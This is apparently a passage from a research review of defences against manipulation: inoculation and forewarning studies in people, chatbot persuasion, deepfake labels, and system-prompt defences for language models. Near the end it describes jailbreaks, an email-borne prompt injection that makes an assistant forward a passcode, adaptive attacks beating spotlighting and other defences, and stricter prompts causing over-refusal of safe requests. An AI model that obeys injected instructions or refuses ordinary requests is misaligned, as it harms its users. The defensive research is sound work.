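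The gain on Instagram was more than four times the gain on YouTube, from a far shorter video, and calls for caution. Instagram's advertising system did not allow random assignment, so van der Linden and colleagues picked the control group by month of birth, and they counted people as treated only if they had watched at least half of the video. People who watch that much of an advert about manipulation probably differ from people who scroll past it. The five-month result is therefore weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give.

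### Better judgement or more suspicion

The sharpest criticism of prebunking came from two psychologists at the University of Southampton, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023). *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* reanalyzed data from five earlier studies of two similar games, Go Viral! and Bad News. The original researchers had compared people's average ratings of news items, which mix discrimination with response bias.

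Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to separate better judgment from greater suspicion. Suppose people rate headlines from 1 (certainly fake) to 7 (certainly true). An analyst first counts only ratings of 1 as "fake", then ratings of 1 and 2, then 1 to 3, and so on. Each cut-off gives a hit rate (the share of fake headlines called fake) and a false-alarm rate (the share of true headlines called fake), and plotting one against the other traces a curve. A game that only makes players more suspicious moves them along the same curve, while one that makes them better judges bends the curve further towards the corner where people catch every fake headline and flag no true ones. Unlike d′, the method does not assume that true and fake items form bell curves of equal width.

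When the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not improve discrimination. Players simply called more of everything false.

Earlier researchers could miss this because the usual score is the gap between people's ratings of true and false items, and that gap can grow just because people become more suspicious. For example, a very trusting person with a d′ of 1 and a c of 1 flags 31 per cent of fakes and 7 per cent of honest items, a gap of 24 points. If a game removes her trusting bias, so that c falls to 0, she flags 69 per cent of fakes and 31 per cent of honest items, a gap of 38 points. She is no better at telling fakes from honest items than she was before.

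Most people don't seem to be gullible, so making them more suspicious could do harm. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, summarise 303 results from 67 papers. In 298 of those results, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, and in 203 they made more mistakes about true news than about false news. Prebunking that only adds suspicion would therefore increase the more common mistake, disbelieving true news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that this mistake can also be more dangerous, since rejecting good evidence about a vaccine may do more harm than believing a silly rumour about phone masts.

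A larger analysis, the preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, points the same way. It is a network meta-analysis, which can compare treatments that were never tested against each other in the same trial, and it uses individual answers from 30,530 participants in 30 experiments. Inoculation and media literacy training made people readier to call information false but did not improve discrimination. Paying people for correct answers did improve it, without changing bias. This suggests that many people can already judge news better than they usually do, and that lack of effort is a bigger obstacle than ignorance of the techniques. Puzzlingly, discrimination improved after three to four weeks, when the effects of a lesson would be expected to fade.

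Defenders of inoculation replied with *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos both helped people tell reliable information from misinformation, and that neither made people more suspicious in general.

Both sides used signal detection theory, and they most likely disagree because they chose different test items. The video experiments compare a post full of emotional language with a bland version of the same post, and anyone who has learned to notice emotional language can tell them apart. If a test also includes a true story told with outrage and a lie told soberly, a person relying on that lesson will flag the true story (a false alarm) and overlook the lie (a miss). The same person could therefore show a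 higher d′ on the first test and no change on the second, and both results would be correct.

The analysts also chose different studies. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked at two games and no videos, and with only five studies they could have missed a modest improvement. The network meta-analysis covered a wider range of interventions. Stafford points out that Simchon and colleagues used only their own research group's experiments. If those experiments share a fault, such as implausibly obvious fakes, adding more of them does not correct it. He also cites an independent 2024 experiment by Hoes and colleagues, which found more scepticism but no better discrimination. Even so, the reanalysis shifted his view back towards thinking that inoculation works.

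Statistical choices can widen the gap. ROC analysis uses every point on a rating scale, but many analyses first reduce the ratings to yes or no. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), the plan for another meta-analysis, would count 1 and 2 on a four-point scale as "not accurate" and 3 and 4 as "accurate", and would drop the midpoint of scales that have one. Somebody whose rating of a fake falls from 4 to 3 has become more doubtful, but the analysis would record no change. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates the effects in all the experiments together and pulls unusual results towards the average. This reduces noise, but it can also understate a result that is unusual for a good reason.

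The people involved have a stake in the answer. Van der Linden helped develop Bad News, co-wrote the reanalysis that defends it and wrote *Foolproof*, a popular book about inoculation. A reviewer in *Boston Review* calls him the theory's most influential modern proponent. Stephan Lewandowsky also co-wrote the reanalysis and worked on the videos. Google helped make the videos and paid for the Instagram study. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham declare no conflicts of interest, though they also argue in their paper for wider use of ROC analysis.

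Pfänder and Altay's planned meta-analysis could help settle this dispute because it would use individual answers from many laboratories. By June 2025 they had processed 13 experiments, none of which tested an inoculation game or video, and they concluded that it was not yet clear whether such treatments improve discrimination. They do not appear to have published a finished version. There is good evidence that prebunking helps people recognise a technique in posts written to display it, but nobody has convincingly shown that it helps them tell true news from false when the true stories are emotional and the false ones are dull.

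### Forgetting and boosters

The effects of training also have to last until people encounter manipulation. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed people for about a month in five experiments with 11,759 participants. They compared a written message, the game Bad News and the video on emotional language. Some participants also received a booster after about nine days.

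The written message concerned a single fact: nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. The attack was a misleading petition suggesting that they disagree. Among people who had not been inoculated, the petition lowered the average estimate of scientific agreement from 84 to 80 per cent. Among those who had just been inoculated, the estimate rose from 85 to 92 per cent despite the petition.

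The table shows effects relative to untreated people. For Bad News, a positive figure means players found misleading posts less reliable. A dash marks a point with no measurement.

| Treatment | At once | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with the treatment repeated or a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written message | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | not significant | not significant |
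| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The written message lost about half its effect in the first eight days and much less in the following three weeks. Forgetting usually slows in the same way. As in the older studies, the effect showed no sign of the early growth that McGuire had predicted.

The game's effect may not have vanished completely. Almost half of the players dropped out before the last test, leaving about 135 people in each group instead of the planned 220, and an experiment of that size could easily miss an effect of 0.2. The table also doesn't show that text is a better medium than a game, because the written message defended one fact against one attack, while Bad News taught six techniques for use on any topic. Maertens and colleagues mention an earlier study in which both a game and a text taught techniques, and the game's effect lasted longer.

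The researchers explain the fading with a memory-motivation model. In this model, a warning makes people want to defend themselves, so they pay more attention to the lesson and remember more of it. The memory later helps them recognise a manipulative post, and the protection weakens as they forget. To test this, the researchers quizzed people about the treatment, asking for example which topic the message had covered, and gave them a questionnaire about their motivation to resist misinformation. Memory generally predicted resistance better than motivation did.

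This is suggestive, but people who pay attention tend to do well on both a quiz and a rating task, so the two scores could rise together without one causing the other. The memory account explains the written experiment especially easily, because the inoculation page stated the scientific consensus and the test then asked people to estimate it. Resisting the petition partly meant remembering the right answer.

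Boosters are a better test, because the researchers assigned them at random. In the last video experiment, one group saw the original video again, another saw a reminder of how emotional language works, and a third saw a video that warned about misinformation without repeating the lesson. After 29 days, the effect was largest in the group that saw the reminder (d = 0.44). In the group that saw the warning it was 0.26, hardly larger than in people who had no booster (0.23), and the warning had improved neither their memory nor their motivation. A bank that wants last year's training to last should therefore remind customers how scams work as well as warning them that scams exist.

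Other boosters fit the model less well. Remembering a lesson may be necessary for resisting manipulation, but it is evidently not enough. The Bad News booster was a five-minute version of the game in which players reviewed three techniques of their choice. It improved their memory of the original game (d = 0.54 compared with people who had played once), but did not restore a significant effect on their judgement of misleading posts. Repeating the written message improved memory more (d = 0.74), but the extra protection over a single reading was small enough to be due to chance. People who watched the whole video twice remembered slightly more than those who saw the short reminder, but were worse at spotting manipulation.

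The video's effect lasted 29 days, but this may also overstate how long it would last outside a study. Maertens and colleagues think that answering test questions straight after a treatment is itself a booster, and most people who see such a video as an advert never take a test.

### Sharing and other conduct

Most of these results cover only people's judgements or intentions. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a preprint that pools 40 studies with 85,373 participants, reports an effect of d = 0.35 on how credible people find misleading content and 0.23 on how likely they say they are to share it. A few researchers have also observed people's behaviour.

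For *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (2025), Wang, Phillips and colleagues built a scrolling feed that let people like and share posts as on a real platform and recorded how long they spent on each one. Participants were never asked to look for manipulation. Partway through, they had to watch either the video on emotional language or a control video, then went on scrolling.

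In two experiments with real tweets, the video had essentially no effect on what people liked or shared. In a third, the feed contained invented posts from the earlier video research, covering all five techniques, and the video again did not reduce sharing of the emotionally manipulative ones. It did so only in the fourth experiment, where every post was either emotionally manipulative or the neutral version of one that was. The effect was d = 0.16, close to the effect on self-reported willingness to share in the original laboratory studies.

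The experiments with real tweets are not an entirely fair test of the video, because an emotional tweet can be honest and viewers had no reason to avoid sharing it. The experiment with all five techniques is harder to dismiss. Participants had just watched the video and the emotional posts were the standard ones, but the video no longer affected sharing when those posts were mixed with other kinds of manipulation. Recognising a technique when a questionnaire names it is much easier than noticing it unprompted, as the woman would have to do during the bank call.

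Gordon Pennycook, a co-author, helped develop a rival approach that prompts people to think about accuracy, so he has a stake too. Some of the evidence from simulated feeds is positive. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed 2,430 people in Britain real misinformation posts on an imitation platform. Inoculation reduced engagement with the posts more than labels marking them as false did.

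The most ambitious attempt to measure behaviour on a live platform failed for practical reasons. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, targeted 967,640 Twitter users who followed accounts that had posted misinformation, with adverts showing either a 30-second inoculation video or a control video. In the pilot, both groups linked to unreliable news sites in 0.47 per cent of their tweets with links. The main study also found no meaningful change in the emotional tone of what people posted or shared.

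But because of Twitter's privacy rules, the adverts targeted only about 30 per cent of the listed users, and only about a quarter of those watched. At most 7.5 per cent of the sample saw a video, and the researchers could not identify them. If the inoculation video had cut links to unreliable sites by a tenth among its viewers, the rate for the whole group would have fallen by less than one per cent of its value. The study could not have detected such a small change, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the video works.

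Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues compared behaviour over different periods around the start of the campaign, from an hour to several days. Significant effects appeared, disappeared and changed direction depending on the period. A researcher who reported only one period from this field trial could have presented noise as a success or a backfire.

The team also explains why a video might change sharing very little even if everyone watched it. Only a minority of users share misinformation, and many of them do so out of habit or political loyalty, not because they were fooled. The lesson can help only people who would have shared a misleading post by mistake, and only if they see one before they forget the lesson. They may soon forget the video on emotional language, since an earlier study found that its effect on recognition faded within 48 hours. In another trial, people who took a quiz about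 spotting internet trolls retweeted less of everything for a week, which looks like the same shift in response bias, this time in behavior.

### Persuasion by chatbots

Unlike a misleading post, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for the theory or against it. One experiment used a model with its safety training undone, but another used the standard GPT-4o that OpenAI offered the public at the time.

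*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes preparing people by letting them experience the failures of AI systems in a safe setting, on the grounds that being told about the failures is not enough. The paper offers a theory but no trial. The best test so far used a much simpler method. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a short text before a conversation with a chatbot. It explained that language models can sound confident without being balanced, that somebody can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

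In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot usually argued against the participant's starting position. Without a warning, participants' views moved an average of 8.4 points toward the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this movement by about 48 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 37 to 60 per cent. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this gave no significant extra protection.

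The text is closer to a forewarning than to an inoculation, as this report uses those terms. It names a technique, the selective use of evidence, but contains no weakened argument and no refutation. Its success suggests that people can put up some resistance on their own once they know that the other side has a motive.

The warning came just before the conversation and the measurements straight after it, so the result resembles stopping the woman as she reaches for the phone more than training her a week earlier. The measurements were also mostly of attitudes. In the housing experiment, participants did choose which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation, but Orchinik and Rand averaged that choice with four survey answers.

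The researchers checked for one side effect, a loss of trust in AI generally, and found no significant change. That is reassuring, but it doesn't measure how well people could tell manipulation from fair argument. Every chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade, and most of the questions had reasonable arguments on both sides, so people whose opinions changed less were not necessarily judging better.

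## Warning people that persuasion is coming

The short text that roughly halved the chatbots' influence in Orchinik and Rand's experiments only told people what they were about to face, without refuting anything. If that is enough, a bank could skip the refutations and tell its customers that somebody will try to persuade them to give up their codes. Psychologists have tested such warnings since the early 1960s and found that they usually help, though less when people don't care about the subject or have no chance to think. Warned people sometimes even shift toward the persuader's position before the persuader has started.

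A forewarning can include information about persuasive intent, about the persuader's topic and position, or, as in many real warnings, about both. If the woman knows only that the next caller wants to change her mind, she can do little except be on her guard. She can prepare answers if she knows he will argue that she should read out her code.

### How a warning might work

The most obvious explanation is advance counterarguing, in which people use the time before the appeal to think of objections. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested this in two experiments published in 1977. They told students that a speaker would argue for something the students opposed, then had them write down their thoughts before the speech. After the speech, the warned students were about three quarters of a standard deviation further from the speaker's position than students who had heard neither the warning nor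 the speech. In the second experiment, some students wrote down their thoughts on the topic without being warned, and resisted the speech about as well. The warning apparently mattered because it made students think about the subject, and simply asking them to do so could have the same effect.

A warning might also change how people listen. In biased processing, a warned person looks for faults in the arguments, so the warning can work even if it comes seconds before the appeal. In a 1979 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo told some students that a recorded message was meant to persuade them, then played it at once. The message was an argument for requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam. Warned students were far less persuaded than unwarned ones when the exam would affect them (d = −1.32), but the warning made little difference when the exam was years away (d = −0.17).

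Reactance requires no thought about the topic. Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people dislike threats to their freedom to decide for themselves and push back to restore it. The woman might refuse the caller because she resents the attempt to persuade her. If reactance is the main process, a warning of persuasive intent should produce the most resistance, because it makes the threat to her freedom most obvious.

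The last proposed process has the opposite effect, moving people towards the speaker's view before the speech. McGuire and Susan Millman suggested in 1965 that people who expect to lose an argument may protect their self-esteem by agreeing early. They can then tell themselves that they thought so all along, and need not feel gullible. Robert Cialdini and his colleagues thought instead that people move to the middle of the scale because a moderate position looks open-minded and is easy to defend.

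### Before and after the appeal

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled the experiments in two groups, depending on whether researchers had measured attitudes before or after the appeal. A positive d means warned people were closer to the persuader's position than the comparison group, and a negative d means they were further away. The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals.

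| Attitudes measured | Comparison group | Studies | d, fixed effects | d, random effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the appeal | No warning | 20 | 0.37 (0.28 to 0.46) | 0.43 (0.28 to 0.58) |
| After the appeal | Heard the appeal without a warning | 17 | −0.38 (−0.48 to −0.28) | −0.42 (−0.63 to −0.22) |
| After the appeal | Heard neither warning nor appeal | 7 | 0.21 (0.06 to 0.37) | 0.23 (−0.15 to 0.61) |

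Warned people moved towards the appeal's position before they heard it. In 16 of the 17 studies, they were then less persuaded by the appeal than people who heard it without a warning. They still tended to end up closer to the persuader's position than people whom nobody had tried to persuade, but this last result is uncertain because the random-effects interval includes zero.

The two results after the appeal give a rough estimate of how much persuasion a warning prevents. If the warned group is 0.21 above people who heard nothing and 0.38 below people who heard the appeal unwarned, then the appeal alone moved people by about 0.59, and the warning prevented nearly two thirds of that. The two figures come from different sets of studies, so the fraction could easily be a half or three quarters.

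The protection is similar in size to the 0.43 that Banas and Rains found for inoculation, but this doesn't show that refutations are unnecessary, because the timing was very different. Wood and Quinn included only warnings that came within 15 minutes of the appeal, whereas inoculation has worked after gaps of days. These experiments therefore give a bank little reason to expect that warning customers in January will protect them from a call in March. Maertens and colleagues' work on boosters gives a reason to doubt it, because a video that only warned about misinformation added almost nothing to people's resistance weeks later.

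### Agreeing early to avoid looking gullible

When people shift toward a message's position before hearing it, this looks more like saving face than a real change of mind, because they shifted most when they had most reason to expect to be persuaded. The shift was large when the warning described the speaker as an expert (d = 0.71) and absent when the speaker was a peer (d = −0.04), though only three studies used peers. It was also larger when people heard that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive (d = 0.88) than when only the experimenter vouched for it (d = 0.34).

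Wood and Quinn give two reasons to doubt that people move towards an expert's view because they sensibly treat it as evidence, rather than to avoid looking foolish. In two studies, people who learned about the expert's appeal but did not expect to hear it did not change their attitudes significantly. In seven experiments, some people heard that the appeal was cancelled, and the difference between warned and unwarned people then almost vanished (d = 0.08). The expert's view would still have been evidence after the cancellation, but people would no longer have faced the threat of losing an argument.

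The evidence fits Cialdini's account less well. If people were retreating to the middle, they should have done so whenever they expected a discussion, even without knowing which side the speaker would take. In the three studies where the warning gave only the topic, they hardly moved (d = 0.11). They also didn't move more when they expected to state their views in public, where a moderate image would have been most useful. However, in two experiments, people who expected to discuss an unimportant topic with somebody who disagreed with them did shift a long way towards the middle.

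Hardly any of these experiments measured self-esteem or embarrassment directly, so Wood and Quinn, like the original researchers, inferred the motive from the pattern of attitudes. Studies with expert speakers also tended to use factual questions and messages described as highly persuasive, so it is hard to know which of the three made people move toward the speaker's view.

Moving towards a speaker's position before the appeal seems to do little lasting damage. McGuire and Millman measured some people's attitudes before the appeal and others' afterwards. The warned group was closer to the speaker than the unwarned group before the appeal (d = 0.24, with an interval that just included zero), but the two were level after it. The risk is greater if people have to act between the warning and the appeal. A voter who concedes a point ahead of a debate and posts a ballot before it starts has already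 acted on the concession. A customer who reads that brilliant criminals posing as bank security are fooling everyone, and half concedes the point in advance, loses nothing unless the criminals call.

### Why involvement decides the direction

In this research, a topic is involving if it will soon affect something that matters to the person. Involvement largely determines whether a warned person resists or yields. Before the appeal, warnings on involving topics moved people's attitudes away from the persuader's position (d = −0.31), while warnings on less involving topics had little effect in the same three experiments (d = 0.07).

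The explanation is that a warning threatens both a person's opinion and her view of herself as hard to fool. If she cares about the subject, she is already inclined to think about it, and the warning directs that thinking toward finding objections. If she doesn't care, she can easily give up the opinion and has only her self-image to protect. Agreeing early protects it and takes very little thought, which is consistent with the finding that distraction had no detectable effect on early agreement.

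The contrast was sharper after the appeal. Six experiments compared high and low involvement directly. Allyn and Festinger (1961), Apsler and Sears (1968), Dean and colleagues (1971) and Petty and Cacioppo (1979) each ran one, and Chen and colleagues (1992) ran two. The table compares warned people with unwarned people who heard the same appeal, so negative figures mean the warning helped people resist it.

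| Experiment | High involvement | Low involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Allyn and Festinger | −0.90 | −0.23 |
| Apsler and Sears | −0.17 | 1.13 |
| Dean and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.62 |
| Petty and Cacioppo | −1.32 | −0.17 |
| Chen and colleagues, experiment 1 | −2.31 | −0.03 |
| Chen and colleagues, experiment 2 | −2.70 | 0.26 |
| Weighted average | −0.92 | −0.01 |

An average of −0.92 is a very large effect for a sentence or two of warning, and it depends heavily on the experiments by Chen and colleagues, which had only 10 and 20 people per group. Without them, the averages are roughly −0.6 and −0.06, a smaller but still clear contrast.

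The experiment by Dean and colleagues found the opposite, but its topics differed in more than their importance to the students. The more involving topic was the election of a disliked politician. The less involving one was annual X-rays for tuberculosis, which was also one of McGuire's truisms. Perhaps a warning is especially useful for beliefs that people have never had to defend, even if those beliefs matter little to them. That would fit McGuire's idea that such people mainly lack a motive to defend them, but one small experiment can't establish it.

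Nearly everyone cares what happens to their savings, and this involvement should help the woman in the bank call resist. The experiments also found that warnings produced more resistance when the appeal that followed was spoken or on video (d = −0.59) than when it was written (d = −0.29). But her involvement depends on her recognising what the call is about. The thief tells her that he is protecting her money, so her concern for her savings may lead her to help him.

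### Time to think

If warned people resist by thinking, they should resist more when they have longer to think. In 1965, Jonathan Freedman and David Sears told high school students that a speaker would argue against letting teenagers drive. Some students got this warning ten minutes before the talk, some two minutes before and some just as it began. The students warned ten minutes ahead changed their minds least.

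Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, warned participants of the speaker's intent to persuade, the topic and position, or the topic alone, either ten minutes before the message or immediately before it. Warning people of the topic and position produced resistance only with the ten-minute delay, while warning them of the intent produced resistance with or without it. These results are consistent with people using the position to prepare specific answers, while knowing the intent simply puts them on guard.

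Across the 17 studies, though, the kind of warning made almost no difference. Resistance was −0.45 for warnings of intent alone, −0.42 for topic and position, and −0.39 for all three pieces of information. Reactance theory predicts that warnings that mention intent will work clearly better, so this result counts against reactance as the main process. Some warned people may still have felt reactance. One of the studies, by Hiromi Fukada in 1986, found that warned people were more worried about somebody manipulating their opinions.

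Wood and Quinn combined the delay results from Freedman and Sears, Hass and Grady, and Petty and Cacioppo's first 1977 experiment, and found that people warned 2 to 10 minutes before an appeal resisted it more than people warned at the last moment (d = −0.34). All three studies used topics that mattered to the participants. In other studies, which mostly used less involving topics, a few minutes' delay did not reliably increase resistance, so the extra time apparently helps only people who care enough about the topic to use it.

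What people do between the warning and the appeal matters just as much. In three studies that had people write down their thoughts after the warning, resistance was strong (d = −0.64). In three others, people did an unrelated task before the appeal, and the warning had no significant effect (d = 0.20). However, the studies by Freedman and Sears and by Hass and Grady also belong to a set in which people filled in a short questionnaire after the warning and then waited. In that set, warned people were on average no more resistant than unwarned people.

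The results on distraction are the most worrying for anyone hoping to stop fraud with warnings. A thief on the phone frightens the victim, hurries her and keeps her talking, which deprives her of the undistracted thinking that makes a warning work. None of the experiments recreated this. They measured opinions on a questionnaire after a speech, and no participant had to refuse a persistent stranger. A bank that wants its warnings to work during such a call should probably also delay the payment, so that the customer has ten quiet minutes to think before the money goes.

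### The illusion of invulnerability

A warning also fails if people think it is meant for somebody else. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, studied this with magazine advertisements that relied on authority figures. Some figures were legitimate experts on the product, while others were not, such as actors or models dressed as experts. The researchers taught students to tell the two apart, which a forewarning alone does not do.

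In the first experiment, trained students found adverts with fake authorities less persuasive and those with real authorities more persuasive. Students who had merely grown suspicious would have found both kinds less persuasive, so the training seems to have made the trained students better at telling the two apart. Most research on warnings lacks this two-sided test. In the second experiment, the training also worked on new adverts, and its effects lasted beyond the session and appeared outside the laboratory.

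The third experiment compared telling people they were vulnerable with showing them. Some students read that people like them could be fooled. Others first looked at an advert containing a fake authority and wrote down how convincing they found it. The researchers then pointed out that anyone who had found it even slightly convincing had been fooled. Resistance was greatest in the students whose own answers showed that the trick had worked on them.

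The assertion probably had less effect because most people think advertising works on others but not on them, so they can agree with a warning and see no reason to act on it. Showing them that they have been fooled removes that excuse. It also raises their involvement, because the subject is now their own judgement.

This seems to conflict with the research on early agreement, in which a threat to self-image made people give way. The difference may be in what people can do about each threat. People who expect a superb speaker can avoid embarrassment only by agreeing sooner, whereas people who have just fallen for a fake expert, and have learned to spot the next one, can avoid it by looking more closely. If this is right, showing people that they are vulnerable needs to come with a usable defence, and a bank that frightens its customers without giving them one could leave them feeling that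 resistance is hopeless. This remains a guess, because Sagarin and colleagues did not test a demonstration without the lesson.

### Labels on AI persuasion and deepfakes

Many proposals for dealing with persuasive AI amount to large-scale forewarning, such as labeling anything a machine has written. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved or how accurate people thought the message was.

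The warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments did reduce persuasion. What readers learned could explain the different results. A label that names an AI as the author doesn't give a motive, and many people expect a machine to be neutral. Orchinik and Rand's text stated the motive, which made it a warning of persuasive intent. Adding the chatbot's position made no significant difference, much as the older studies found little difference between kinds of warning. The two experiments also differed in other ways, such as one using a single written message and the other a conversation, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of stating a motive.

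Labels can be far more specific with deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated recordings of people. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and warned some of them that it was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence, but many people still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who said they believed the warning.

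Research on eyewitnesses suggests that the wording of a warning matters. In a typical experiment, people watch a film of a crime or accident, then read an account that contains a false detail, such as a stop sign where there was a yield sign. Many later remember the false detail. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, pooled 25 papers in which a warning came after the false account and just before the memory test. The warnings cut the effect of the misinformation to less than half its usual size. These were not forewarnings, but they show that a warning can still help people who have already seen false information.

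The vaguest warnings mentioned that the writer of the account was inexperienced and might have made mistakes. The most exact named the false detail, which almost eliminated the effect in one 1993 study. Warnings that explained why the experimenters had planted false details seemed to work especially well, although only three studies used them. A label reading "this video is fake because the company fabricated it to test viewers" may therefore work better than one reading "altered content".

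Blank and Launay also found that the warnings had almost no effect on people's memory of details that nobody had tampered with. Some warnings about AI, however, have made people doubt true information. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that general warnings about deepfakes made people disbelieve real political videos without helping them identify fabricated ones. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that an AI label lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

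The difference probably comes from how precisely each warning identified its target. An eyewitness who hears that one account contains errors can set it aside and rely on her own memory of the film. A voter who hears that deepfakes exist doesn't know which videos to discount and has no memory of the events to check them against, so she can only doubt everything a little more. In signal detection terms, a general warning can do little except move the threshold for judging something fake. A specific and correct label adds information, so it can improve discrimination between genuine and fake material. Specificity also makes a mistaken label more damaging, because people who trust the label will discard genuine material along with the fakes.

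### Warnings in a model's prompt

The closest equivalent to a forewarning for a language model is a line in the system prompt saying that some of the text to come may try to manipulate it. A developer can add such a line in a minute, without changing the weights. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) described an early, much-cited method of a similar kind, the self-reminder, in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. They placed the user's message between two short instructions telling ChatGPT to be responsible and not to produce harmful content. This reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in their tests from 67.21 to 19.34 per cent. The models of 2023 were much easier to jailbreak than today's, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

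A self-reminder restates a rule without warning that somebody may attack it, so it is not quite a forewarning. In the bank call, the equivalent would be a sticker on the woman's phone that reads "never share a code". The sticker might work better than a warning, since she would see it during the call. Its content resembles McGuire's supportive message, but unlike that message, it arrives at the same time as the attack.

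Prompt injection requires a different defense, because the danger lies in material that the model has to read to do its job. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposed marking that material so that the model can tell it from its instructions. The simplest version puts a delimiter at each end of the untrusted text. A stronger one inserts a special character between all the words, and the strongest encodes the whole text, which the model must decode as it reads. The system prompt explains the marking and tells the model never to follow instructions in the marked text.

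If the woman's email assistant uses the version with the special character, the thief's hidden order to forward her passcode reaches the model with carets between the words, while her own request to summarise the inbox has none. The assistant only has to recognise where the order came from, not judge whether it sounds suspicious. Hines and colleagues reported that spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50 per cent to under 2 per cent, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

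Those attacks were not designed to beat the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including spotlighting, with attacks tailored to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. An attacker who knows what a warning in a prompt says can argue against it as easily as against any other text, and one who can try thousands of wordings will usually find one that works.

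A more forceful prompt may also make the model refuse honest requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth's 2026 measurements suggest how large this effect could be, though their prompts told models when to refuse and did not warn them of manipulation. Their strictest wording raised the refusal rate by about 5 percentage points for unsafe requests and by little more than 1 for safe ones. At those rates, if one request in a hundred is unsafe, the model refuses about 25 more safe requests for each additional unsafe one it refuses. The stricter prompt barely changed how well models told unsafe requests from safe ones, so its effect was much like that of a general warning about deepfakes on voters.

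Marking can in principle avoid this trade-off, as a specific label can, because it gives the model a fact about each piece of text that the text itself does not contain. It causes problems instead in tasks where the user wants the model to follow instructions in the untrusted material. If the woman asks her assistant to do whatever her accountant's email requests, a model that ignores every instruction in an email will not do what she asked.

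### Whether a prompt warning is a counterpart

A plain warning in a system prompt passes the test of input. A self-reminder passes less clearly, because it omits the warning. Marking, which puts a caret between every two words, resembles the banner that office email systems put on messages from outside the company, but people aren't given text marked this way.

The comparison between people and models is weaker when it comes to how a warning works, because a model normally has no time to think between the warning and the attack. If it reasons in writing before it answers, it has already read both, so its reasoning is closer to biased processing than to advance counterarguing. A developer could give the model that time by having it write out objections before it sees the untrusted text, as Petty and Cacioppo's students did before the speech. If this made no difference to the model's resistance,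 advance counterarguing would be a poor description of what a prompt warning does.

McGuire and Millman's explanation of early agreement should not apply to a model, which has no self-image to protect. But a model could reproduce the behaviour without the motive, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing in which people defer to experts, save face and claim to have held an opinion all along. A researcher could adapt the old experiments to check this by telling a model that a renowned expert is about to argue against its stated view, asking for the view again, and then announcing that the expert has cancelled. If the model moved towards the expert and then moved back, it would match the pattern in human attitudes. That would still not show that it was avoiding embarrassment, which the psychologists never quite showed for people either.

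Just as general warnings can make people distrust genuine videos, stricter prompts make models refuse harmless requests. But involvement, which matters so much in people, has no obvious equivalent in a model that loses nothing when an attack succeeds. Models also don't forget a warning over time as people do, because they receive the full system prompt in every conversation. The warning stops protecting the model as soon as the developer deletes it from the prompt.

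## If-then plans for moments of pressure

Warnings work mainly by making people think, but a phone scammer gives the victim little chance to do so. With an if-then plan, people decide days earlier, while calm, what they will do and what will prompt them to do it. During the call, they only have to notice the prompt and act.

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer introduced the term "implementation intention" for if-then plans in 1993, to distinguish them from goal intentions. A goal intention specifies what a person wants to achieve, such as "I intend to keep my codes private", but not when or how she will act on it.

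### How a plan works

Gollwitzer and Oettingen, in *Planning Promotes Goal Striving*, trace the effect to two mental changes. First, the cue becomes easier to notice. In one experiment, people had to concentrate on one stream of speech while other words played in the background. Words describing the cue distracted them more if they had made an if-then plan than if they only had a goal.

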